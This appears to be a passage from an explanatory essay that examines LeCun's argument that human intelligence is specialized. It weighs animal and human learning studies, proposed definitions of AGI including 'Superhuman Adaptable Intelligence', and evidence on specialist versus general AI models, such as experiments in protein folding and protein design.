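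Assumptions can also make people do worse. Dubey and colleagues made another small game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. All thirty players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. This is a small example of the kind of blind spot LeCun describes, though any of the players could have understood the mistake once someone pointed it out.

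### Remembering like a chimpanzee

LeCun often points out that other animals beat people at some tasks, and a chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to be an example. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported a test in which five different numerals appeared at random places on a touch screen and then turned into white squares. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Someone guessing would be right once in 120 attempts. Ayumu got about 79% right even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students did much worse, and their scores fell as the time got shorter. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the students' average.

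The comparison wasn't fair to the students. Ayumu had been learning numerals since he was four and had practised related tasks. On the test itself, each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. In another experiment, after practice, two students did substantially better than Ayumu.

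People do much worse when the test shows more numerals. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the test online and attracted about 170 players. With five numerals, 66 players came within five percentage points of Ayumu, although this version was easier because it always used 1 to 5 and never skipped a number. With nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best regular player managed 18%. Chimpanzees have reportedly got eight numerals right about 80% of the time. People may well have a real disadvantage with longer lists, but nobody has given them the years of practice that the chimpanzees had.

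A good memory for flashed numerals also doesn't mean a better memory in general. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed many kinds of experiment and estimated that chimpanzees can hold one to three items in mind while working with them, about as many as a child of four or five. The traditional figure for human adults is five to nine. The size of the difference depends on the task, though. In an experiment described in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, chimpanzees had to search boxes without returning to any they had already chosen. The best of them remembered at least four, and one young animal remembered more than seven.

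### What training changes

Practice can greatly improve people's memory for one kind of material without changing the underlying limit very much. In the 1980s psychologists taught people to turn strings of digits into dates or familiar objects and store them along an imagined route. After 86 sessions, one of them could repeat 90 digits read out at one a second, although the researchers had chosen digits that suited the dates he knew. An earlier volunteer, a keen runner, had learned to remember about 80 digits by treating them as running times, but he could still recall only about six consonants.

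Echolocation is an even better test, because Goldfeder and colleagues themselves chose it as something animals do that people can't do "at a high level". Bats make sounds and use the echoes to find their way. In *Human click-based echolocation* (2021), Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues taught 14 sighted and 12 blind people, aged 21 to 79, to do it by clicking their tongues. The volunteers had 20 sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks, and anyone who could see wore a blindfold or closed their eyes when practising navigation outside the laboratory.

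In one task, the volunteers had to say which of two discs was larger. They started at 54% correct, hardly better than guessing, and reached 79%. In another, they had to tell which of four ways a board was tilted. They improved from 38% to 69% correct, where guessing would give 25%. They also listened to recorded echoes to find their way through virtual mazes. By the fourteenth session, they completed 94% of the mazes, up from 62%, and took 48 seconds on average instead of 119. They did about as well in mirror-image mazes that they hadn't practised, so they hadn't just memorized the routes.

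Norman and colleagues also asked people to judge the discs without clicking. They did no better than guessing in any of the 20 sessions, so they needed the clicks to judge the discs. Blind people who had echolocated every day for more than ten years were better at this task than the trainees, getting 91% correct. But in the mazes, the trainees caught up with these experts on most measures, and the sighted trainees were a little faster, although only four experts took that test. Three months later, all 12 blind volunteers said they could get around better.

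LeCun's co-authors gave echolocation as an example of a task far from those people evolved to do, so his argument can't be defended by saying that echolocation is close to the ancestral task of locating things by sound. More plausibly, an old ability, such as hearing where a sound comes from, can support a new skill that looks very different. Reading works like this too. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain for it, but nearly everyone can learn to read if taught. Readers use a part of the visual system that originally helped to recognize objects.

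Learning a skill of this kind may not improve related abilities. Thaler and Norman (2021), in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization*, found that the same training taught blind volunteers to use echoes but didn't make them better at locating ordinary sounds.

People also cannot learn to echolocate as well as bats, however much they practise. *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance* (Thaler, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) found that experienced blind echolocators can detect a 3-centimetre change in the distance of an object half a metre away. But most of the energy in tongue clicks is in sound waves about ten centimetres long, which hardly bounce off a moth. Many bats use waves shorter than a centimetre, which are too high-pitched for people to make or hear. Equipment can overcome part of this limit of the mouth and ears. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein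 and colleagues described a headset that sends out ultrasound and slows the echoes down until people can hear them. Without any training, sighted volunteers could use these echoes to judge how far away an object was and whether it was to the left or right.

### Special-purpose modules and general ability

Psychologists have long argued about whether the mind has a general ability to learn and reason or a collection of special-purpose mechanisms. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the best-known defenders of the second view, think evolution gave people many mental modules, each designed for a problem their ancestors met often, such as choosing a mate or avoiding predators. Their favourite example is a module for detecting cheats.

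The main evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually far fewer than a quarter of people get this right. When the cards instead show what four people are drinking and how old they are, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, the logic is the same, but most people immediately check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

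Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have a mechanism for catching those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. If so, it should work without much help from general thinking ability. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (2013) describes three experiments that tested this. People with less general mental capacity did worse on the abstract puzzle but not on the version about cheats. Younger adolescents caught cheats as well as older ones did, and people caught them just as well while doing a second task.

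These results fit the theory, but they show only that people detect cheats automatically, and a skill can become automatic through practice. Adults can't help reading a word they see, for example, though they had to learn to read. People are also good at detecting violations of safety rules, such as wearing gloves to handle blood, even though breaking these rules cheats nobody. Cosmides and Tooby explain this with a separate module for hazards, and point to a patient with brain damage who was much worse at detecting cheating than safety violations. Critics reply that people may find it easier to look for someone breaking a rule than to work out whether a rule is true.

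LeCun's argument doesn't depend on who is right about modules. A single learning mechanism could still be good at only a small family of tasks, and a mind with enough modules could be very versatile. Cosmides and Tooby themselves think people are flexible because they have more modules than other animals. So evidence of special-purpose mechanisms doesn't show that people are good at only a narrow range of tasks.

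Researchers who argue that intelligence is general often cite the general factor in human test scores. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed evidence of a similar factor in rodents and primates. They consider this evidence consistent with general intelligence in these animals, but say further tests are needed. They also suggest a compromise between the two views, in which some modules develop on their own with fixed content, while others start as learned skills and later become automatic. Reading would belong to the second group, and detecting cheats could belong to either.

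The replies published with their review questioned the inference from test scores to mental abilities. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make much the same objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Scores on different tests can rise and fall together without a single ability behind them. If some mice in a group are ill, for example, they will do worse than the others at mazes, at remembering smells and at running on a wheel. A general factor is therefore weak evidence against LeCun, and studies of what people can learn are more informative.

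### How broad people are compared with other animals

New Caledonian crows have more specialized minds than people do. They are skilled at making and using tools, and can solve complicated physical problems. People routinely apply the same kind of reasoning to tools and to colleagues, but *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition* (2015) reports that the crows' understanding of tools didn't help them understand that another crow could be useful in the same way. They could solve a task that took two birds, but apparently without understanding that they needed a partner.

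*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) argues that there is no "one cognition" on which all animals can be ranked. Experiments comparing young children with apes support this. *Trust and Cooperation* describes how the psychologist Michael Tomasello's group gave similar tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the apes on problems involving space, objects and causes, but were far better at understanding and cooperating with others.

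This seems to support LeCun's claim that people are specialized for dealing with one another. But the specialization is unusual because it gives people access to almost everything that anyone else has learned. The plumber would not have learned calculus or chess without teachers and books. A talent for learning from others lets people learn a much wider range of things than any other animal that we know of, even though their eyes, ears and working memory are unremarkable. It also makes what they learn depend heavily on where they grow up and who is willing to teach them.

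In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of starvation and exhaustion at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The two men had been eating nardoo, a local plant that slowly poisons people if it isn't prepared properly. The Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it, and they took in John King, the last member of the party, who survived.

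## Why LeCun rejects the term AGI, and what he would call the goal instead

LeCun has disliked the term "AGI" since at least 2019 because he does not consider human intelligence general. He first preferred to call the goal of AI research "human-level AI", then "Advanced Machine Intelligence" (AMI), and then "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). These names mean quite different things, and the paper that proposes SAI argues against the human standard that "human-level AI" relies on.

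### From "human level" to AMI

"I don't like the term AGI," LeCun told Fridman in 2019, because "it implies that human intelligence is general". According to the AI Podcast transcript, Fridman suggested "artificial intelligence" instead, and LeCun offered "human level". LeCun was already suspicious of people who raised money with grand claims about intelligence, and recalled that some had fooled investors by saying they had "the algorithm of the cortex" and asking for $50 million.

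In May 2022, LeCun posted a numbered list of "obvious facts" about AI on Facebook. Number zero was "there is no such thing as AGI". He added that "Human Level AI" may be a useful goal, "but even humans are specialized". Choe (2022) reproduced the post in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* and agreed with most of it, but complained that LeCun had left out evolution, which gave rise to intelligence.

LeCun took the same line in 2023. He denied that there is such a thing as AGI but expected machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* discussed these remarks that August, along with a talk he had given at MIT.

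In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would try to build AGI. LeCun, who worked at Meta, told TIME later that month, "I hate the term." He insisted that the mission of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research team, was human-level intelligence, but admitted, "This ship has sailed, it's a battle I've lost". A few answers later he spoke of "AGI, or human-level AI" as if they were the same thing.

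The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024), a report on a Meta event in London that April, quoted LeCun's view that "human intelligence is nowhere near general". He told the audience that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence, but not soon.

In a lecture at Columbia University on 18 October 2024, LeCun again said of AGI, "I hate that term", and suggested "Advanced Machine Intelligence", a name Meta had already adopted internally, according to Currin (2024), in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*. He also kept using "Human-level Intelligence", which was in the lecture's title and which he still preferred in January 2025 at CES, a technology show in Las Vegas. The headline of PYMNTS's report on that appearance, *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*, is misleading, because he was attacking the attempt to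 get there with LLMs.

In Paris in February 2025 he called AGI "kind of a misnomer". According to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his team pronounced AMI as *ami*, the French for "friend". He then said such systems would need world models learned from the senses, lasting memory, the ability to plan and reason, and safety built into their design rather than added through later adjustments.

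That list describes a research programme. Nobody could say when a machine has become "advanced", whereas you can check whether it plays chess as well as a person. LeCun's objection to the word "general" doesn't apply to "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI), because that term implies so little about what a machine can do.

AMI soon became the name of his company. Brown University (2026) reported in April that AMI Labs had raised over $1 billion. In his remarks at Brown, two months after the SAI paper, LeCun still used his oldest name for the goal, "human-level intelligence", when he complained that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope that LLMs would reach it. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, covered his appearance at the RAISE conference in July and used AMI only as the company's name.

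Also in July 2026, LeCun posted that "The G in AGI is nonsense". Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, rejected the term that month too and said that the company does not chase labels, although it is named after its founder's substitute for AGI. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026), suggested that rejecting the term might be a way to present AMI Labs as the company that puts science first.

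In seven years LeCun's language has become harsher and he has added support for his argument, but his basic reason is the same. In 2019 he relied on the wiring of the visual cortex and the number of possible functions. The main explanation in the 2026 paper is evolution, which Choe had missed in 2022.

### How the SAI paper judges definitions of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the AI must already be able to do tasks or only learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. OpenAI's definition, for example, is about doing important human tasks, while Chollet's is about learning. Goldfeder and colleagues leave out definitions that require consciousness, because engineers would have nothing to test.

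They then set three requirements for a definition. It must be feasible, meaning that what it describes could in theory be built. It must be consistent, so a definition of general intelligence must describe intelligence that is general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

One of the definitions they test was published in October 2025 by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, including LeCun's fellow Turing laureate Bengio. It takes ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, such as mathematics, general knowledge, and reading and writing, and gives each one 10% of the total score. Another, proposed earlier by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, uses a series of levels that rate an AI's breadth separately from how well it performs.

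| Definition | What the AI must do | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult's range and skill in mental tasks | Not consistent | Human thinking isn't general |
| Hassabis | Do nearly any mental task that people can | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet | Learn new skills efficiently | Not consistent | He calls people general only "in a limited sense" |
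| Morris and colleagues | Do a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Not feasible | Finite resources can't provide this without learning |
| Legg and Hutter | Reach goals across all computable environments | Not feasible | No finite system could do well in so many |
| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not assessable | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

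OpenAI's wording appears twice in the original table. Goldfeder and colleagues mistakenly credit the first entry to Morris and her colleagues and call it inconsistent. Their verdicts on the two entries are compatible, because they explain that a definition may fail in several ways and that they mention only one.

The verdicts of inconsistency depend on what the goal is called. If Hendrycks and his co-authors had called theirs "human-level AI", the name LeCun had preferred since 2019, it would have passed the second requirement. It does well on the third because it gives ten separate scores. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that copying people is too narrow a goal, but this isn't one of their three requirements.

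The verdict on Legg and Hutter is mistaken because they proposed a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing can reach the top of it. The weakness of their formula is that nobody can compute it exactly, so it should have failed the third requirement instead.

Morris and her colleagues ask for a wide range of tasks, not an infinite number. Some person can do each of those tasks with a finite brain, so it's hard to see why a machine couldn't do them all in theory. They also count learning new skills among the abilities an AGI would need, so they don't ignore adaptation.

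The objection to OpenAI's definition is fairer, but it doesn't rule the definition out. A researcher could test an AI on a random sample of paid work, much as pollsters survey a sample of voters, and draw a new sample each year as jobs change.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and his co-authors define an SAI as a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to tasks that people can't do, as long as those tasks "have utility". A newly switched-on SAI doesn't need to know how to fix a boiler, but it must be able to learn to do it better than a plumber.

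LeCun and his co-authors would measure progress by how quickly an AI acquires new skills. They reject any fixed checklist because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, and they think comparisons with people are useful mainly in the early stages. LeCun's older term, "human-level AI", treated human ability as the target, while the new proposal treats it only as a level to surpass.

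Goldfeder and colleagues suggest two promising routes to SAI. One is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its data, so nobody has to label the data. The other is world models, which have long interested LeCun and are the business of his company. They add that SAI doesn't require any particular design.

They include the utility condition to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks. They admit they haven't defined utility, mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities, and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument.

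This condition is in tension with LeCun's case against human generality. Almost all the functions he counts are random tables, but when he and his co-authors describe what AI should aim for, they exclude such tables as useless. If they judged people by the same standard, the plumber's failure to memorize a million coin tosses wouldn't matter, and she might be able to do a large share of the remaining tasks. They can reply that they never call SAI general. But if useless tasks don't matter when deciding what kind of intelligence to build, it's unclear why they should matter when describing human intelligence.

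### Does SAI meet the three requirements?

SAI isn't feasible if its definition is taken literally. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can learn to do better at it than a careful person. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" in the definition would fix this.

The part about tasks that people can't do is harder to fix. A program that could determine whether any given program will ever stop would be useful to software companies, but Turing proved that no such program can exist. So nothing could qualify as an SAI if it had to be able to learn *every* useful task. Requiring only some of them would be a very weak condition, because calculators already do useful sums that no person could do in a lifetime. Goldfeder and colleagues presumably mean a wide range of useful tasks, but that is the same requirement Morris and her colleagues set.

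SAI passes the paper's test of consistency because the term doesn't imply generality. The paper has a smaller inconsistency, though. In the abstract, an SAI can learn to exceed people at anything *important* they can do, while the formal definition covers any task. An AI that could learn medicine but never learn to whistle would qualify only under the abstract.

SAI is also very broad for a goal meant to promote specialization. Hassabis included nearly all mental tasks, and SAI includes physical ones as well. Most people would call a single machine that could learn all of this general. LeCun and his coauthors could answer that a team of specialist systems would satisfy the definition, but then they would have to explain whether to measure how fast the team learns or how fast each member does.

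The requirement that SAI be assessable is the most problematic, because "speed" could mean several things. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, trained for about nine hours and played some 44 million games against itself. It learned chess in far less time than any child, but it needed far more games than the plumber, who reached a decent club standard after perhaps a thousand. Chollet's definition deals with this by taking experience into account, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't say whether they measure speed in hours, examples or computing power.

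They also don't say whether the time a system takes to learn a task includes its earlier training. Developers spend months training an LLM on trillions of words, after which it can learn a new card game from a page of rules in seconds. The LLM is a slow learner if that training counts, but a very fast one if only the card game does, in which case SAI would favour the kind of system that LeCun considers a dead end.

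LeCun and his coauthors are wrong to treat utility as a side issue. Suppose one AI can learn surgery in a day and plumbing in a month, and another can do the reverse. To say which learns faster overall, you have to decide how much each skill matters. Without a definition of utility, there is no way to choose or weigh the tasks, so SAI has the same problem they found in OpenAI's definition, an open-ended list of tasks.

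A definition could address these problems if it covered a wide range of useful tasks, chosen by an agreed method, and was based on how much experience an AI needed to reach a given standard on them. Such a definition would be feasible and testable, and very close to Chollet's.

### Early responses to the proposal

Much of the published reaction to SAI has been friendly and brief. Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which first appeared in Forbes, called the paper "a much-needed pivot for the industry". Philippe Wyder, one of the paper's co-authors, had told the writer about it. *Posts about AGI* was also favourable and argued that specialized systems would be safer because their makers could limit what they do.

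In March 2026, a blogger posted his immediate thoughts on the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. He agreed that human intelligence is specific rather than general and that AGI has no good objective definition, but he disagreed with the paper's argument about specialization.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* summarized the paper for a wider audience but misreported one of its claims. The article said the authors claimed that the brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems "even under idealized conditions", but they were describing brains with finite memory, time and attention. This matters because Hassabis's defence of human generality depends on the idealized case.

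### Is it only a quarrel over a word?

LeCun has given people reason to see the dispute as one about words, by calling it a question of vocabulary and by using "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably when talking to TIME. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that the term misleads researchers about their goal and hides how anyone could reach it.

There is better evidence that the term AGI has consequences outside the laboratory. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on such a declaration. An AI researcher quoted anonymously by 蕃新聞 said that AGI means human-level test results to some people, consciousness to others, and, to venture capitalists, whatever gets the companies they have invested in valued at $10 billion.

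These are good reasons to want a precise definition, but not to prefer LeCun's names to the existing one. If investors had pursued "SAI" instead, there would now be legal disputes over what counts as utility.

### The case for keeping "general"

The best reason to keep the term AGI is that it distinguishes systems people can use for many purposes from those built for one. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) describes how a small group of researchers adopted the term in the 1990s, when the field had fallen out of favour. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about building real thinking machines. Chess programs could already play very well, so the group needed a name for a different kind of system.

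Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence. Musser explains that the range of tasks a system can handle is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first LLMs could barely write a sensible paragraph, but they were general because people could ask them about almost anything. Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI therefore arrived "when we started to have language".

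LeCun's replacement terms lose this distinction. "Human-level AI" refers to a level of ability, which a program can reach at chess without being able to do anything else. "Advanced" doesn't refer to breadth either. The definition of SAI includes breadth, but the name emphasizes "superhuman", the quality people already confuse with generality.

Even so, some people who popularized "AGI" agree with LeCun on important points, and they can do so without giving up the term. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", much as the SAI paper does. Joscha Bach, another early advocate, thinks a truly intelligent machine would learn far better than people from far less reading, which is close to the SAI measure.

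Another option is to measure breadth instead of arguing about the label. Krakauer suggests the term "Dimension of Intelligence", roughly the number of separate abilities behind an AI's test scores. In his data, a single factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began training models specially for reasoning. That could mean AI is becoming more specialized beneath its general ability, though he had only four models in the later group.

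### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

In the same month as the SAI paper, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current LLMs already have general intelligence. They informally define it as the ability to do almost all the mental tasks a person can. Johnson, writing for their university, explains that they require breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence in each. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

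They look for evidence at three levels. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. Other researchers at the same university found in March 2025 that people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any people achieve it. They conclude that the best LLMs have reached the first two levels.

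They also reply to common objections. They argue that an AI's mistakes don't disqualify it, because people also misremember things and make confident mistakes. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require much movement, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesizer. Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with the last point, citing the "coffee test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, as a sign that language alone isn't enough. Hawking couldn't have passed that test for much of his life, so it is a poor test of intelligence, though a good test of whether an AI could do physical work such as plumbing.

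*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the technical-sounding term meant the same thing. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in their title may be yes in one sense and no in another. That description is as much a problem for LeCun's preferred name as for "AGI".

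Chen and colleagues don't answer LeCun directly. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran at Daily Nous, they call the view that nobody has general intelligence, not even people, "coherent and philosophically interesting", but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have shared their assumption that people have general intelligence, because Turing had a precise idea of universal computation but never clearly applied it to intelligence.

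Their conclusion, however, depends on whether individual people have general intelligence. Chen told Johnson that if they do, "current LLMs do too". LeCun could accept that conditional claim and deny that people have general intelligence, although he would also deny that LLMs are anywhere near human level.

He and Chen disagree more deeply about learning. Critics point out that LLMs need vastly more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good as one who took a year. The two masters do play equally well, but by the measure Goldfeder and colleagues propose, the one who took a year is ten times better. The two groups of researchers could therefore agree about everything an LLM can do and still disagree about how intelligent it is.

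## Whether machines must specialize too

LeCun doesn't think specialization will stop machines from matching people. On the podcast where he called general intelligence an illusion, he said that machines will "absolutely" match people in all domains. He expects this to happen gradually, and thinks something close to human or dog intelligence could arrive in five to ten years at best, but might take 20 or more.

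LeCun's claim that human intelligence is specialized is irrelevant to whether large language models can reach human level. If the human mind can do only a limited range of tasks, a machine needs to do only those tasks to match it, which if anything should be easier. Whether training on text is enough depends on what those tasks require and what a model can learn from text.

### Why LeCun doubts language models

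LeCun doubts LLMs because of the kind of data they learn from. Text is a string of tokens from a fixed list, so a model can give every possible next token a probability. Signals from the physical world are continuous and noisy, and nobody could list everything a camera might record in the next second. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said LLMs have succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thinks an AI that acts in the world needs a world model to plan with, and that this model should leave out unpredictable details. For instance, a driver has to anticipate whether the car ahead will brake, but not how the leaves beside the road will move.

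Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument about long answers. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it continues. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun supposed that every token has the same small chance $e$ of being a mistake that ruins the answer. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is right is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

With one such mistake per thousand tokens on average, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has about one chance in 22,000. But the formula applies only if the model never corrects a mistake. Newer models often correct theirs, and they can run code to check their work. OpenAI's models could hardly have solved the Navier-Stokes problem if every mistake had made the final answer wrong.

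### The argument that specialists win

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that AI *should* specialize, which doesn't follow from the fact that people do. They point to biology, where an animal that can live in many environments has traits that suit each one to some extent, but never the best combination for any of them. They expect AI to face similar pressure to specialize, because users will drop a model that costs too much or makes too many mistakes for one that fits the job better.

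Generalists also do well in nature. Rats live in far more places and cope better with change than koalas, which eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves. And while an animal has to carry all its abilities in one body, a company can train a large model once, run many copies of it, and use only part of the network for each request.

Another of their arguments concerns planning. You can describe a planning problem as a list of facts that are true or false and the actions that change them. A hundred facts allow about $10^{30}$ situations, and no known method plans efficiently in every such problem. A specialized planner can avoid the worst cases because its makers know what kind of problem it will face. But a general planner can avoid them too if it recognizes what kind of problem it has and uses a suitable shortcut, as the plumber does when she goes from fixing a leaking pipe to playing chess.

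Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold. DeepMind designed and trained it only to predict how proteins fold, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. They infer that a single system that folded both proteins and laundry would probably do worse at each task than a specialist, so the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry".

They accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge. They therefore expect the builders of future protein models to need less knowledge of biology. But they think a protein model will still do better if it works only on proteins.

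### When one task interferes with another

The technical part of their argument is about what happens when one network learns two tasks. In training, each task pushes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would reduce its own errors. If the network takes a small step that combines both pushes, the error on the first task changes by about

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_1 \rVert^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2\right)$$

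- $L_1$ is the error on the first task, say folding proteins.
- $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients, which record how the error on each task changes as each weight changes.
- $\eta$ is the size of the step.
- $\lVert g_1 \rVert^2$ is the benefit the first task gets from its own training, and it is never negative.
- $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is positive if the two tasks call for similar changes and negative if they call for opposite ones.

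If $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative and larger in size than $\lVert g_1 \rVert^2$, the step makes the network worse at folding proteins, a harm researchers call negative transfer. If $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is positive, practising the second task speeds up learning the first. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with shared structure can help each other, but their case for specialists depends on the harm being common and hard to avoid.

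Two experiments from 2026 found opposite effects in the same general model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the model on questions about the shapes of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two parts of a chain touch. Its average score on ten tests of spatial, scientific and other reasoning rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, with gains on all ten. When the researchers shuffled the training answers, the average fell slightly, so the model must have learned something from the proteins themselves. Google's Gemma model, however, gained nothing from similar training.

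Much the same team later got a worse result. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen to work with protein structures, using text that was three-quarters protein tasks. Its accuracy on 350 general knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers. This time they changed all of the model's original weights, whereas in the earlier experiment they left those alone and trained a small set of additional weights. That may explain the difference, though they also used different tests. Still, interference seems to depend a lot on the training method.

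Whether specialist models outperform general ones also depends on the size of the network. In 2023 a large group of laboratories pooled data from 22 kinds of robot and trained shared models on it. A small shared model usually beat the specialists on robots that had little data of their own, but not on robots that had plenty. A much larger model, with 55 billion weights, beat the specialists on those robots too. The argument from limited resources therefore becomes weaker as developers build larger models.

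### General models against specialists

Proteins are a fair test because Goldfeder and colleagues chose them. On AlphaFold's task, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, specialized models are still ahead. Liu and colleagues asked four leading chat models to do this without tools and scored their answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22, and a randomly generated chain scored about 0.14.

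Calpha did much better. It scored 0.81 on the set of proteins its makers used during development, but ESMFold, a specialist, scored 0.87. On a harder set the scores were 0.64 and 0.76, and on a third there was no clear difference. Calpha is also only partly a general model. One specialist network helps Qwen read the sequence, and another turns Qwen's output into a shape. When Liu and colleagues left Qwen out and connected the two specialists directly, the results were better for long chains and about the same for medium ones. They had trained the two systems differently, which may explain part of the difference.

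General models have done better at designing new proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes small proteins that the company's general-purpose GPT-6.2 designed to bind to five target proteins. The model reasoned about how each protein might fit its target and wrote ordinary computer code to explore possible shapes. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them, or about 11%, bound to their targets. Eighteen of the 35 were for one target and only one was for another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

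Specialized models did part of this work, supplying the amino-acid sequences and helping choose which designs to make. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the 11% with the 19% that the makers of RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, reported in their original paper. But those figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show which system is better.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialists in tests run on a computer.

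| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design a protein around a fixed piece of structure | 43.7% | RFdiffusion, 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% | Proteina, 17.1% |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% | DiffDock-L, 50% |

The 43.7% came from a model that OpenAI hasn't released. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on that task. Some of the test answers may have been in the general models' training data. RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and DiffDock-L from 2024, so newer specialized models might do better. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that specialized models do better than general ones.

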